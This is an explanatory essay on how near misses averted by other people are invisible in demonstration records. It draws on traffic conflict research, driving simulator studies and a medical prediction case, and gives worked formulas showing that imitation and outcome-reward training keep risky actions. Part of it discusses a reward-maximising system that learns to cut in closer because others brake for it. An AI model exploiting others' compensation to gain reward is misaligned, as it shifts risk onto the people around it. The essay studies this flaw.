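# Near misses hidden by others' compensation as a flaw in learning from human demonstrations

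## Near misses and learning from demonstrations

A near miss is an event that almost causes harm. On the road, harm is often avoided because someone other than the person who made the mistake brakes or swerves in time. These near misses are a problem for AI systems that learn from demonstrations, which are records of someone doing a task. Developers can train a self-driving car on logs of human driving, or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands) on logs of earlier work. If the demonstrator does something dangerous and another person prevents the harm, the record may show no sign of danger, and the system can learn the dangerous action as ordinary practice. Since the 1960s, traffic engineers have faced a related problem in judging the safety of junctions where few crashes have happened, and they have developed ways to find near misses in everyday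 traffic.

Suppose car A merges onto a motorway at 22 metres per second (about 79 km/h), 12 metres ahead of car B, which is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h). B gains 8 metres on A every second, so the gap halves to 6 metres in the 0.75 seconds B's driver takes to react. The driver then brakes hard, at 6 m/s². B takes another 1.3 seconds to slow to A's speed, and the gap shrinks by another 5.3 metres, leaving the cars about 0.7 metres apart. If B's driver had reacted a tenth of a second later, the cars would have touched. If the driver had not reacted at all, B would have hit the back of A 1.5 seconds after the merge, still closing at 8 m/s.

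A's driver is the initiator, whose action was leading to harm, and B's driver is the responder, whose reaction prevented it. The braking was compensation, which roughly means that the merge would have ended in a crash without it.

Now suppose that only A carried a recorder. The file holds A's trajectory (its position over time), speed, steering and any impact. It shows a steady 22 m/s, smooth steering and no impact. A driver who merged with 120 metres to spare could have produced the same file. If A also had rear-facing sensors, the file would show B closing in and then slowing, so an analyst could find the danger afterwards, but only by looking for it.

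### What a learning system takes from the record

A system that learns a task needs feedback on how well it is doing. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes two ways a human expert can provide it. The expert can demonstrate the task, and the training algorithm then uses the difference between the system's behaviour and the demonstration. The expert can instead evaluate the system's actions, giving positive rewards for desirable ones and negative rewards for undesirable ones.

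Imitation learning trains a system to choose the actions that demonstrators chose in similar situations. In A's record, the situation is a slip road joining a moving lane, and the action is to move over at 22 m/s. Training makes the system more likely to do the same. No step checks whether the merge was good, because the demonstrator's choice is itself the standard of correctness. That is reasonable as long as the demonstrator is an expert, and A's driver may well have been one for most of the journey. But training treats the merge as just as correct as everything else the driver did.

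Outcome-based learning is training on a reward that depends only on how an episode ended. Suppose a developer awards one point for joining the motorway without contact and deducts one for a crash. A's merge earns the same point as the merge with 120 metres to spare, because the reward doesn't take B's braking into account. Santana's broader description of rewards allows for a human judge who scores individual actions, and a judge who noticed B braking could mark the merge down.

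Learning from outcomes has one advantage over copying a fixed set of records, which gives a system no further information about its merges. A system that practises and collects rewards will sooner or later cut in ahead of a driver who reacts too late, and the penalty for that crash will count against the habit. How much protection this offers depends on how often crashes happen.

### Why crash records are too rare and too late

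Crashes are very rare per mile driven. In the first half of 2026, the official US fatality rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). Less severe crashes are more common, but still rare at any one place. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) describes a freeway merge in California, where Highway 101 meets Highway 880, with a rate of hard braking about 70 times the state's freeway average. (The paper counts any slowing beyond 3 m/s², half of what B's driver did.) Even at this exceptionally dangerous merge, there was an average of one crash every six weeks over a decade, so drivers went on merging for weeks at a time without one.

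Crash data also arrive late. As Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a crash can guide decisions only after it has happened, been reported and been matched to a location. According to research that Lightburn (1984) reviewed in *The Development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, engineers need roughly three years of accidents at most sites for a statistically reliable sample. If the road layout or traffic changes during that time, the earlier accidents no longer reflect current conditions at the site.

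Many accidents are never recorded. In the 1970s, estimates of the share of US accidents that people reported ranged from 20 to 50 per cent. Zegeer and Deen argued for other kinds of evidence in that decade, in *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety*. In Britain the law required a report only when someone was hurt, and insurers knew of about six damage-only accidents for every injury accident. Even complete records would contain little information about the seconds before impact. Lightburn notes that the people involved often want to prove their innocence or are too shaken to know what happened.

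Accident counts are also unreliable when they are small. Engineers in Kentucky had used accident data to identify 208 spots as hazardous. Field inspections found that 99 of them needed no improvement. Those spots had been listed because of chance, and their accidents fell back to normal levels the following year. Zegeer and Deen then compared one year's accidents with the next at 60 intersections, which averaged 11.1 accidents a year. A forecast based on the previous year's count had a margin of error of plus or minus 10.9, almost 100 per cent of the average.

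### How traffic engineers came to study near misses

Researchers instead counted something more frequent. Lightburn quotes a 1981 definition of "accident surrogates" as events other than accidents that are related to accidents, predict them, and are common enough to observe readily. Similarly, a surrogate safety measure is a quantity computed from ordinary traffic that stands in for crash risk. Traffic volume is the easiest measure to collect, but two junctions with equal volume can differ greatly in danger, so researchers wanted a measure more closely related to crashes.

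In the 1950s, researchers rode with bus and lorry drivers and noted errors or near accidents, and one pilot study in 1957 collected drivers' reports of "accidents that almost happened". Observers largely decided for themselves what counted. From 1966, a series of British studies by Quenault used a test drive and a stricter rule. An action by the driver counted as a near accident if it forced that driver *or another driver* to take avoiding action or make an emergency stop. Under this rule, A's driver would be recorded as causing a near accident because B had to brake. Quenault also recorded "risks", and later explained that these would have become accidents or near accidents if certain things outside the driver's control had been different.

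The method that lasted came from General Motors, which had asked its research laboratories whether its cars performed differently in traffic from other manufacturers' cars. The researchers considered filming sites continuously and studying near misses, but rejected both. Instead, Perkins and Harris (1967), in *Traffic conflict characteristics*, introduced the "traffic conflict", which they defined as any potential accident situation. Lightburn describes a conflict in practice as either a traffic violation or an evasive action by a driver facing an impending accident. Observers stood about 100 yards back from an intersection and counted brake lights, and the researchers sorted the events into five classes. One was the weave conflict, in which a vehicle changes lanes and the vehicle behind has to brake.

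Car A's merge fits that class, and an observer would have recorded it by watching car B. Perkins and Harris had found a way to record a dangerous action by its effect on the other party, even if there was no collision and the car that caused the trouble moved normally.

Brake lights are a crude signal, though, because they come on in both emergency stops and normal braking, as Grayson, Hydén and colleagues (1984) observed in *The Malmö Study* when describing the early American work. Drivers also brake for comfort, so a count of every brake light can be little more than a count of cars. In 1971, Spicer addressed this in Britain by grading conflicts from 1 (precautionary braking, collision very unlikely) to 5 (serious collision), with rapid braking or a sudden lane change to avoid a collision at grade 3. Spicer's observers spent a little over four days at a rural dual-carriageway junction with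 a bad accident history. Conflicts at grade 3 and above followed the same pattern over the day as the previous five years of injury accidents, with a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.015 for conflicts of all grades together. The study covered only one site, but it gave researchers a strong reason to separate serious conflicts from the rest.

Spicer's grades still depended on an observer's judgement. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed replacing that judgement with a physical measure, the time left until the two vehicles would collide. This is the idea behind time to collision (TTC). TTC and post-encroachment time (PET), the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, became standard measures of how close an encounter came to a collision.

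By 1977 several countries had their own techniques, and researchers met in Oslo to compare them. They agreed on a general definition that road users are in conflict when an observer can see them come so close in space and time that "a collision is imminent if their movements remain unchanged". A later version, which Gettman and Head adopted for the US Federal Highway Administration in *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, refers to a "risk of collision" instead of an imminent one. Both versions depend on what would happen if the road users kept moving as they were, regardless of how the encounter ends. Car A's merge is a conflict even though nobody was hurt, and it would have been the same conflict if B's driver had reacted more slowly and the cars had hit. But neither version distinguishes the road user who caused the danger from the one who removed it, which is the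 information that matters for training data.

### Interactions, conflicts and near misses

Engineers now commonly sort traffic events into three nested groups. Salah and colleagues trace this ordering to Hayward's scale and to later work by Archer and by Laureshyn. Interactions are everyday encounters between road users, such as two cars passing through a junction well apart. Conflicts are interactions that approach a collision under some model of how the parties move or behave. Near misses are conflicts severe enough to deserve explicit review, and analysts usually identify them by setting a threshold on a surrogate safety measure. Car A's merge is a near miss on any sensible threshold.

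Zegeer and Deen used a longer scale of eight steps, which starts at traffic volume and ends at fatal accidents. Near misses share the fourth step with severe conflicts, just below the minor collisions that people usually don't report. Accident files cover only the top three steps.

The events below those steps are far more common. At eight urban T-junctions, Lightburn found about 275 conflicts for every injury accident, and earlier researchers had found about 2,000 for every injury accident at rural dual-carriageway junctions. If six damage-only accidents accompany each injury accident, as the insurers' figures suggested, the T-junction ratio comes to roughly forty conflicts for each collision of any kind. A developer who penalised only collisions would leave those forty conflicts unpenalised. Many of them were mild, and the ratio would differ on other roads, but the penalty would apply to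 only a small part of the behaviour that leads to crashes.

Training AI systems on such records raises two questions. The first is how engineers detect these events in traffic, and whether their measurements can identify which party created the danger as well as the danger itself. The second is whether the method also works on AI training data. Driving logs at least contain positions and speeds, while a software agent's record contains messages and commands, and the party who compensates for the agent's mistake may be a colleague who restores a deleted file before anyone misses it.

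## What it means for someone else to have prevented the harm

Because a prevented crash never happens, compensation has to be defined counterfactually, by comparing the recorded event with one in which the responder did something else. A reaction counts as compensation if harm would have followed had the responder carried on as before. B's braking counts because B would otherwise have hit A.

The test is close to the one researchers agreed on in Oslo, but the Oslo definition assumes that both road users keep moving as they were. This test changes only the responder's behaviour and keeps A's motion as recorded. If A had accelerated at 3 m/s² straight after merging, it would have cleared B by about a metre without any help. That would still be a conflict under the Oslo definition, but any braking by B would not have been compensation. Keeping A's motion fixed is a simplification, because A's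 driver might have sped up or steered away on seeing B fail to brake. B's braking can therefore be counted as preventing a collision that A would have avoided alone.

The definition also needs a time limit. If A merged 120 metres ahead and neither driver changed anything, B would still hit A after 15 seconds. Without a limit, B's driver would count as compensating just by easing off the accelerator at some point, and so would anyone who catches up with a slower car. A limit of a few seconds excludes these cases. Analysts have to choose the exact number when they compute the counterfactual from data.

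### Four ways an unsafe act can end without harm

Compensation is only one reason a dangerous merge can end well. Suppose A's driver moves over without looking. If the lane is empty, the driver is lucky. If the driver notices B halfway across and steers back onto the slip road, the driver has corrected the mistake without help. If A swerves too far and a barrier keeps it out of oncoming traffic, a built-in safeguard has limited the damage.

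One way to tell compensation, recovery, safeguards and luck apart is to imagine the event with something removed and ask whether harm follows. The thing removed is the responder's reaction for compensation, A's own correction for recovery, and the barrier for a safeguard. Luck is different because nothing in the event prevented the harm, so a crash would require adding a car that was not there.

A's own file would show a swerve back onto the slip road or an impact with a barrier. It would show nothing unusual if the lane was empty or if B braked, but these two cases carry different risks. A driver who never looks depends on thin traffic, so the danger grows with every extra car in the lane, whereas one who depends on others to brake can avoid a crash even in heavy traffic, as long as the others pay attention.

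Regulators have tried to stop automated cars from relying on luck. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval standards for systems that drive a car on motorways. A system that detects no vehicle in the lane it is about to enter must still assume that a car is at the edge of its rear sensors' range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

### Hard cases

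Some drivers take a gap because they expect others to follow a convention of making room. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty on which many countries base their traffic rules, recommends that drivers in built-up areas slow down, and stop if necessary, to let a bus leave a marked stop. If a bus driver signals and pulls out, and the car behind would have hit the bus without slowing, the car driver's slowing is compensation. Both drivers behaved properly, but the bus driver depended on the car driver to prevent a crash. In a town where nobody followed the convention, the same manoeuvre would cause crashes. The treaty allows for this risk by still requiring bus drivers to take precautions against accidents.

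A responder may also brake needlessly. If A merges 120 metres ahead and B's driver brakes hard at once, B has not compensated for anything, because no crash was coming within the next few seconds. An observer counting brake lights would still have recorded a conflict. Often some of the braking is needed. Had A merged 30 metres ahead, B would have been 24 metres behind after the 0.75-second reaction time, and slowing at about 1.3 m/s² would have been enough. A imposes only the braking B needs, so if B's driver brakes at 6 m/s² anyway, most of that is due to B's driver. Needless braking can also make B an initiator, if a third car behind has to swerve.

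Both drivers can be at fault. Suppose the speed limit at the merge is 80 km/h (about 22 m/s), so B is far above it. At the legal speed, B would not have gained on A at all, so the danger would not have arisen without both A's merge and B's speeding. B's braking is still compensation, but both drivers are initiators.

The definition fails when either of two reactions would have been enough to prevent the harm. For example, two cars meet on a narrow road, each slightly over the centre line, and both drivers swerve back. If neither had swerved, they would have collided head-on, but either swerve alone would have prevented the crash. Since neither swerve was necessary, the definition counts neither as compensation.

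George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, met the same problem in simulations of how road users restrict each other. Each agent moves on a grid and can stand still or move one to four squares in any of four directions. To find out whether one agent restricts another, the researchers replace the first agent's move with standing still and count how many safe moves the second gains. In one scenario, a robot and a pedestrian block the same moves of another pedestrian, who gains safe moves only if both are made to stand still. The researchers therefore test groups as well as individuals.

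The same remedy works for near misses. An analyst can remove the two reactions one at a time and then together, and treat the pair as compensation if harm follows only when both are gone. This takes more work, since there are 127 possible groups to check when an agent has seven others around it.

The cautious driver who slows early is harder to handle, because slowing early removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose B's driver sees A on the slip road, guesses that A will merge and eases off at 1 m/s² for the eight seconds before it does. By the time A moves over, B has slowed to A's speed and is 44 metres behind instead of 12. Nobody brakes hard and the cars never come close. If "as before" refers to B's speed at the moment of the merge, no harm would have followed and there was no compensation, but if it refers to B's speed before the driver began to respond to A, there would have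 been a crash.

The second reading fits the purpose of the definition better, so the comparison should start from the responder's first reaction to the initiator. Even then, A's record looks just as good whether the driver reasonably took the gap after seeing B slow down or would have moved over regardless, taking the same risk as before.

Common definitions of near misses leave out cases where someone responds early. The National Academies Press reproduces the definition of a near crash from the 100-car study, an American project that recorded everyday driving. The definition covers events that require a rapid evasive manoeuvre by the subject's vehicle or any other vehicle. B's hard braking would therefore count, but easing off over eight seconds would not.

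Some responses involve no change in speed. Houtenbos and Stelling (2011), in *Een vervolgstudie naar sociale vergevingsgezindheid*, showed people two films, shot from a driver's viewpoint, in which a cyclist approached a crossing from the left, and asked how they would react and why. Some said they would only become more alert, and the more experienced drivers anticipated more than the less experienced ones. These were questionnaire answers, so they show what people thought they would do. But alertness can decide the outcome. In A's merge, a tenth of a second separated a near miss from a collision, and an alert driver can easily react that much sooner.

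### Causing a conflict and being at fault

If B's driver compensated for A's merge, A's merge was a cause of the danger. Whether A's driver was at fault depends on the rules. Under the United Nations convention, drivers joining a motorway from an acceleration lane must make sure beforehand that they will not endanger those behind, and drivers joining without one must give way. A's driver would have broken either rule, so the merge that helped cause the danger was also A's driver's fault.

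Drivers who cause a conflict often haven't done anything wrong, and drivers who do something wrong often don't cause one. The bus driver caused a conflict but did nothing wrong, while the driver who merged into an empty lane without looking broke the rule but caused no conflict. If B was speeding, A's driver might reasonably have judged the gap by assuming that B was obeying the speed limit.

Even judgements about cause depend partly on what people expect of each other. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, made this dependence explicit in the measure on which the later group version builds. It compares the number of safe moves an agent has left with the number it would have had if another agent had followed a prescribed default:

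(safe moves under the default − safe moves in fact) ÷ safe moves under the default

A positive score means the other agent was "assertive", and a negative score means it was "courteous". A score of 1 means it left no safe move.

In one of the paper's examples, two agents share a lane and the default is to stand still. The agent on the left moves one square to the right, which cuts the other agent's safe moves from six to five. The score is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the move counts as assertive. If the default is instead to move one square to the right, as on a road where nobody may stop, the same move scores zero, because an agent that follows the default restricts nobody by definition. The paper treats causal responsibility as a precondition for blame, which is a separate judgement.

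*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) presents a version for continuous movement. It takes its default from a model of how pedestrians avoid each other, and describes this as only one way to set the default. In a near miss, A's merge looks less assertive if the default is that drivers on the motorway make room than if it is that they hold their speed. The definition of compensation partly avoids this dependence on the default by using the responder's earlier motion as the baseline.

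For someone selecting training data, cause is more useful than fault. An action that works only because others brake is risky to copy even if it was legal, since the next driver may not brake. Fault still matters in deciding which behaviour to correct when both parties contributed.

### Where cooperation ends and imposed risk begins

Traffic would stop if drivers could never make others slow down, so the law forbids this only in some cases. The United Nations convention defines giving way as not moving if this might force other drivers to change speed or direction "abruptly". A driver who has to give way may therefore still cause others to adjust gently. The convention does not specify how much braking is abrupt.

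United Nations Regulation 157 sets numerical limits on how much an automated lane change may affect an approaching car. The system should aim not to make that car slow down at all. If traffic makes some slowing necessary, the approaching car must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², after a short allowance for reaction time, and must never come closer than the distance the automated car travels in one second. The braking limit rises to 3.7 m/s² in more urgent cases, when the system has a fault or its driver doesn't take over when asked, and it has to change lanes to reach a safe stop.

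Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, wrote the ordinary limit as a minimum distance with three parts. Applied to A's merge, these are:

- 3.2 metres that B gains on A during a reaction time of 0.4 seconds
- 10.7 metres that B gains while braking at 3 m/s² down to A's speed
- 22 metres that A travels in one second

The total is about 36 metres, and A left 12. The rule doesn't bind human drivers, but by this standard A's merge was far outside ordinary cooperation.

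The same regulation also requires an automated car to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in front of it, as long as the movement was visible in time and the time to collision exceeds a minimum. At A and B's speeds, that minimum is about 1.02 seconds, or roughly 8 metres. If both cars were automated, A would break the rules by merging with a gap of less than 36 metres, but B would still have to prevent a crash if the gap was more than about 8 metres. This overlap is a sensible safety margin, but it also means that a well-designed B would hide most of A's violations.

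Mattas and colleagues examined 7,832 lane changes recorded on German motorways and found that 43 per cent fell short of the minimum distance regulators require of a machine. A system that copied ordinary motorway driving would therefore copy many such lane changes. But a lane change can break the rule without anyone having to compensate for it. If a driver moves in 20 metres ahead of another car when both are travelling at 25 m/s, the gap is less than one second, but the car behind doesn't have to brake to avoid a crash. The 43 per cent is therefore not the share of lane changes that needed compensation.

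A limit on braking captures only part of the difference between cooperation and imposed risk, which also depends on who acts first. When B's driver slows before A takes the gap, B's driver has a choice and A can see the decision before moving. That choice is gone if A moves first and leaves room for only one response. This also makes the early responder hard to classify under the definition, because B's driver may have been offering a gap that A accepted, or may have been protecting both cars from a driver who was coming over anyway.

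### Who relied on whom in a driving simulator

Researchers have seldom measured how much one group of drivers relies on others to slow down. In the Netherlands, de Haan, Stuiver and colleagues (2022), in *Other road users’ adaptations to increase safety*, compared younger and older drivers in a simulator. They recruited 37 people aged 18 to 26, all students, and 46 people aged 59 to 71 who did paid or voluntary work for at least 20 hours a week. The participants sat in an open cabin on a moving base, surrounded by five screens that gave a 270-degree view. Simulator sickness caused 3 of the younger and 16 of the older participants to drop out during practice or later, but each ride still had data from at least 30 people per group. (The paper uses "compensation" for what older drivers do to make driving easier for themselves, such as slowing down.)

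The researchers programmed the surrounding cars to adjust their speed according to their distance from the participant and the difference in speed. In one task, participants twice joined a busy two-lane motorway with a 120 km/h limit. The car behind started at the same distance from every participant. It slowed more when a participant moved in closer or at a lower speed, and did not slow if the participant was faster and more than one second ahead.

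Younger drivers merged at 99.6 km/h on average and older drivers at 80.6 km/h. The rear car had to slow in 23 per cent of cases behind younger drivers and 33 per cent behind older drivers. When it slowed, its median peak braking was 0.9 m/s² behind younger drivers and 1.77 m/s² behind older ones. Among the older drivers, the rear car tended to brake harder when the merge was slower.

The pattern reversed at crossings. Participants on a rural road had to cross three busy intersections, where the gaps between passing cars grew from one second to ten as they waited. Both groups typically accepted a five-second gap, but the younger drivers took the first one and the older drivers waited about ten seconds longer for the third. Other traffic did not have to slow down in 53 per cent of the younger drivers' crossings and 81 per cent of the older drivers' crossings. When cars did have to slow, how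 hard they braked did not differ reliably between the two groups.

| | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Merges in which the rear car slowed | 23% | 33% |
| Median peak braking when it slowed | 0.9 m/s² | 1.77 m/s² |
| Crossings in which other traffic held its speed | 53% | 81% |

The older drivers' cautious habit of taking more time made them less dependent on others at a crossing but more dependent on them at a merge. So a driver can't be labelled as reliant on others without specifying the situation.

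The difference between 23 and 33 per cent could be chance, since each group had about 35 people merging twice and the paper reports no significance test. The difference at crossings is much larger. The other cars were simulated, so their braking followed the program's rules, and a real driver might have reacted later or changed lanes. The program slowed the rear car to keep its distance, and the researchers did not rerun the merges with that car holding its speed, so some of the reactions they measured may not have prevented a crash. A peak of 1.77 m/s² is well below the 3 m/s² that Regulation 157 allows, so at least half of the older drivers' merges that slowed the rear car would count as acceptable cooperation on that measure.

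Human compensation is less dependable than programmed compensation. In one further task, the participants had to compensate when a car pulled out of a parking place two seconds ahead of them. Three hit it. Most avoided it, but many of them did so by driving around it in the oncoming lane, which would have been dangerous if someone had been coming.

### Social forgivingness

Dutch road-safety policy has treated compensation as something to encourage. The Netherlands bases much of its road design on Sustainable Safety, a set of principles whose 2005 update added "social forgivingness". *Social forgivingness*, a 2010 fact sheet from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, defines this as the willingness to anticipate another road user's potentially unsafe action and to act so as to prevent or limit the consequences. For example, a driver might slow down for a cyclist who seems about to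 take right of way wrongly. A driver with priority who stops to let cyclists get out of the rain is merely being social, because nothing unsafe was about to happen.

The principle starts from the fact that people will always make mistakes. Hard shoulders and fences around obstacles, which SWOV calls physical forgivingness, can keep some mistakes from causing harm, and other road users can compensate for more. Children, older people, disabled people and new drivers need this most. Forgiving drivers have to be able to anticipate the mistake and be willing to help. Houtenbos and Stelling's respondents who described no forgiving reaction tended to mention their own right of priority.

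SWOV cautions in its fact sheet that a place where people forgive more is not automatically safer than one where they forgive less, since traffic lights may achieve the same result with less need for goodwill. The table in SWOV's *How did Sustainable Safety develop?* shows that social forgivingness is no longer a separate principle in the third edition of Sustainable Safety (2018).

The fact sheet does not discuss whether forgiveness hides errors from the people who make them, but de Haan and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that it does. Compared with the other rides, older participants rated merging as less effortful than younger participants did. Slowing down had made the merge easier for them, although the rear car had to brake harder. The ratings don't show whether participants noticed the rear car, but an easy merge gives a driver little reason to change.

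Refusing to compensate would be a terrible way to teach the initiator, because it would cause a crash. It would be better to tell the initiator afterwards, but traffic provides few ways to do that. The United Nations convention allows drivers to sound the horn only to avert an accident or, outside built-up areas, to warn another driver that they are about to be overtaken. B's driver could therefore sound it while braking, but not a few seconds later to tell A's driver what had just happened.

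## Why imitation and outcome rewards both keep the risky action

A driver who never hears about a near miss will probably drive the same way tomorrow, and a system trained on that driver's records has even less chance of finding out. The argument that the system will keep the dangerous habit has four premises:

1. Some demonstrated actions were safe only because someone else reacted.
2. The training signal is the same whether there was no danger or someone averted it.
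3. A system that learns from this signal therefore treats both kinds of action as equally good.
4. When the system is in use, the people around it may react less reliably than the people around the demonstrators did.

If all this is true, the system will sometimes take the action when nobody prevents the harm.

Human driving demonstrations very likely contain risky actions that other people compensated for. Conflicts far outnumber crashes, and a conflict ends in a collision unless someone changes course or speed. Sometimes the driver who caused the conflict does this, but probably not always. The rest of the argument depends on how training uses the records.

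### The imitation objective

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. As Santana describes it, the algorithm breaks every trajectory into separate pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. It then adjusts the system's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ) is the probability the system assigns to action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, and the sum runs over all the pairs. Taking logarithms makes the calculation easier without changing which parameters are best.

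Each term in the sum covers one situation the demonstrator faced and the action they took in it. In the pair for A's merge, the situation is the slip road (with B 12 metres behind, if A had rear sensors) and the action is to move over. B's driver brakes 0.75 seconds later, when A is already in the lane. The braking can therefore appear only in the situations of later pairs, where A's action is to drive straight on, and nothing in the formula connects it with the decision to merge.

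A system with rear sensors can distinguish a 12-metre gap from a 120-metre one and learn that drivers merge less often into the shorter gap. But the formula gives it no way to learn that merging there was a mistake. Suppose 100 demonstrators faced the 12-metre gap and 5 merged. If π is the system's probability of merging, these records contribute 5 ln π + 95 ln(1 − π) to the sum. This contribution is largest where its slope, 5/π − 95/(1 − π), is zero, which happens at π = 0.05. The best-fitting system therefore merges 5 per cent of the time, whether B's driver had to brake hard for those five merges or did not need to brake at all.

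For continuous actions such as a steering angle, Santana gives a different formula, the squared distance between the recorded action and the system's prediction. Predicting the average of the recorded actions minimises this distance. A dangerous angle pulls that average as strongly as a safe one equally far from it.

Behavioural cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, as Santana points out, and for A's merge that assumption is false.

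### The outcome reward

For outcome-based learning, the same problem takes the form of a short sum. Let b be the benefit of an action, such as the time a driver saves by merging now. Let p be the chance that the action creates a collision course, q the chance that someone else then averts the collision, and C the cost of a crash. The expected reward is

b − p(1 − q)C

Take b = 1, p = 0.02 and C = 10,000. One merge in fifty then puts two cars on course for a collision, and a crash costs ten thousand times what a merge gains. The result depends heavily on how reliable the other drivers are:

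| Share of collisions others avert (q) | Expected reward per merge | Expected crashes in 10,000 merges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.98 | −3 | 4 |
| 0 | −199 | 200 |

At q = 0.999, 10,000 merges create about 200 collision courses, and other drivers resolve nearly all of them. There is about an 82 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 merges ends in a crash. In that case the average reward is exactly 1, the same as for a merge that carries no risk.

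A far more careful merge can also have an expected reward of 0.8. Suppose it creates a collision course only once in 50,000 attempts, but nobody is able to avert the crash. Then p = 0.00002 and q = 0, so the expected reward is again 1 − 0.2. The careless merge endangers people a thousand times as often, but both get the same expected reward because it depends only on the product p(1 − q). If the other drivers become less attentive and q for the careless merge falls to 0.98, its expected reward drops to −3. The careful merge stays at 0.8 because other drivers could not avert its crashes anyway.

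Combining imitation with an outcome reward still leaves near misses unpenalized. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, trained simulated cars on recordings of human driving with a weighted sum of the likelihood formula above and an outcome reward. The reward deducted one point for every time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle and one for every step in which it was off the road. Adding this simple penalty reduced the failures that imitation alone had produced, but it counts only collisions that happen, so a car that forced another to brake to avoid one would lose no points.

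### Why a reward maximiser can become bolder

An imitator that fits its records well relies on others as often as people did. In the example, it merges into the 12-metre gap 5 per cent of the time because people did. A system that maximises reward is not limited to that rate. If waiting on the slip road gives no reward and merging gives an average reward of 0.8, the best policy is to merge every time.

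Over 10,000 opportunities, the imitator would make 500 of these merges and create about 10 collision courses, while the reward maximiser would create 200. At q = 0.999, neither would be likely to crash. If q fell to 0.98, the expected number of crashes would be 0.2 for the imitator and 4 for the reward maximiser.

The reward maximiser may also find actions that no demonstrator tried. Suppose cutting in even closer raises the benefit from 1 to 1.3 but doubles the chance of a collision course to 0.04. At q = 0.999 the expected reward is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, more than the 0.8 for the original merge, so training favours the closer merge, which relies on other drivers to avert twice as many collisions.

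A developer could respond by raising the crash penalty, C. At C = 100,000, the original merge loses 1 on average even at q = 0.999, and a system given the true crash rate would stop making it. But if a system learns only from its own experience, the size of C makes no difference until its first crash, which takes 50,000 merges on average.

The least certain part of the argument is how far q would fall once a system is in use. It could fall if a developer trained the system in a town where drivers readily make room and sold it in one where they don't. Two cars running the same software might also each rely on the other to give way. But q could rise if automatic emergency braking made other cars more dependable than those in the training data. The example shows only that a small fall in q can greatly increase the number of crashes. At q = 0.98 other drivers still avert 98 per cent of the collisions,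 but there are twenty times as many crashes as at 0.999.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A medical project in the mid-1990s showed how a model can underestimate a risk when people have averted the harm. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their programs, designed to learn readable rules, produced a rule predicting that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that it brought their risk below average.

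The hospital staff were the responders here, and their care was the compensation. The records showed only how patients fared with that care. A hospital that followed the model would have sent asthmatic patients home, removing the care that made the prediction true.

The researchers' most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma error, for instance by deleting asthma from the data, they couldn't inspect the networks for similar errors. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but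 the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on data from the same project, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. A reader who knew medicine could spot these patterns because the model showed each condition's effect separately. In a driving system, the equivalent pattern would be a willingness to merge into short gaps, and it would be spread over a network's parameters.

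Extra care may not fully explain the asthma pattern. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied patients already critically ill with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6 per cent of the 125 with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4 per cent of the 2,327 without asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, an analysis of Covid-19 patients in Spain, found 22 per cent lower odds of death among those with asthma. Doctors might admit asthmatic patients earlier in their illness, which could produce the same figures, so these studies don't rule out extra care as the explanation. Researchers can't settle the question by withholding treatment. Whatever the cause, the pneumonia model's predictions applied to patients who received the usual care, and the hospitals planned to use those predictions to decide who should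 receive that care.

Prediction models for Covid-19 had the same problem. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that if developers ignore the treatment patients received, the model estimates the risk under that treatment. If a doctor then uses the estimate to decide whom to treat, the treatment changes and the estimate is no longer valid.

Counting treatment as a bad outcome creates the opposite error. A model that predicts "death or intensive care" also assigns high risk scores to patients whom doctors merely prioritized for intensive care. Counting all hard braking as a crash would be a similar mistake, because some braking is needless.

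### How people judge near misses

Experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) suggest that having a human judge score individual actions may not solve the problem, even though the judge can see that B's driver had to brake. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Students gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, as did NASA employees and contractors. Ratings after a failure were significantly different from both.

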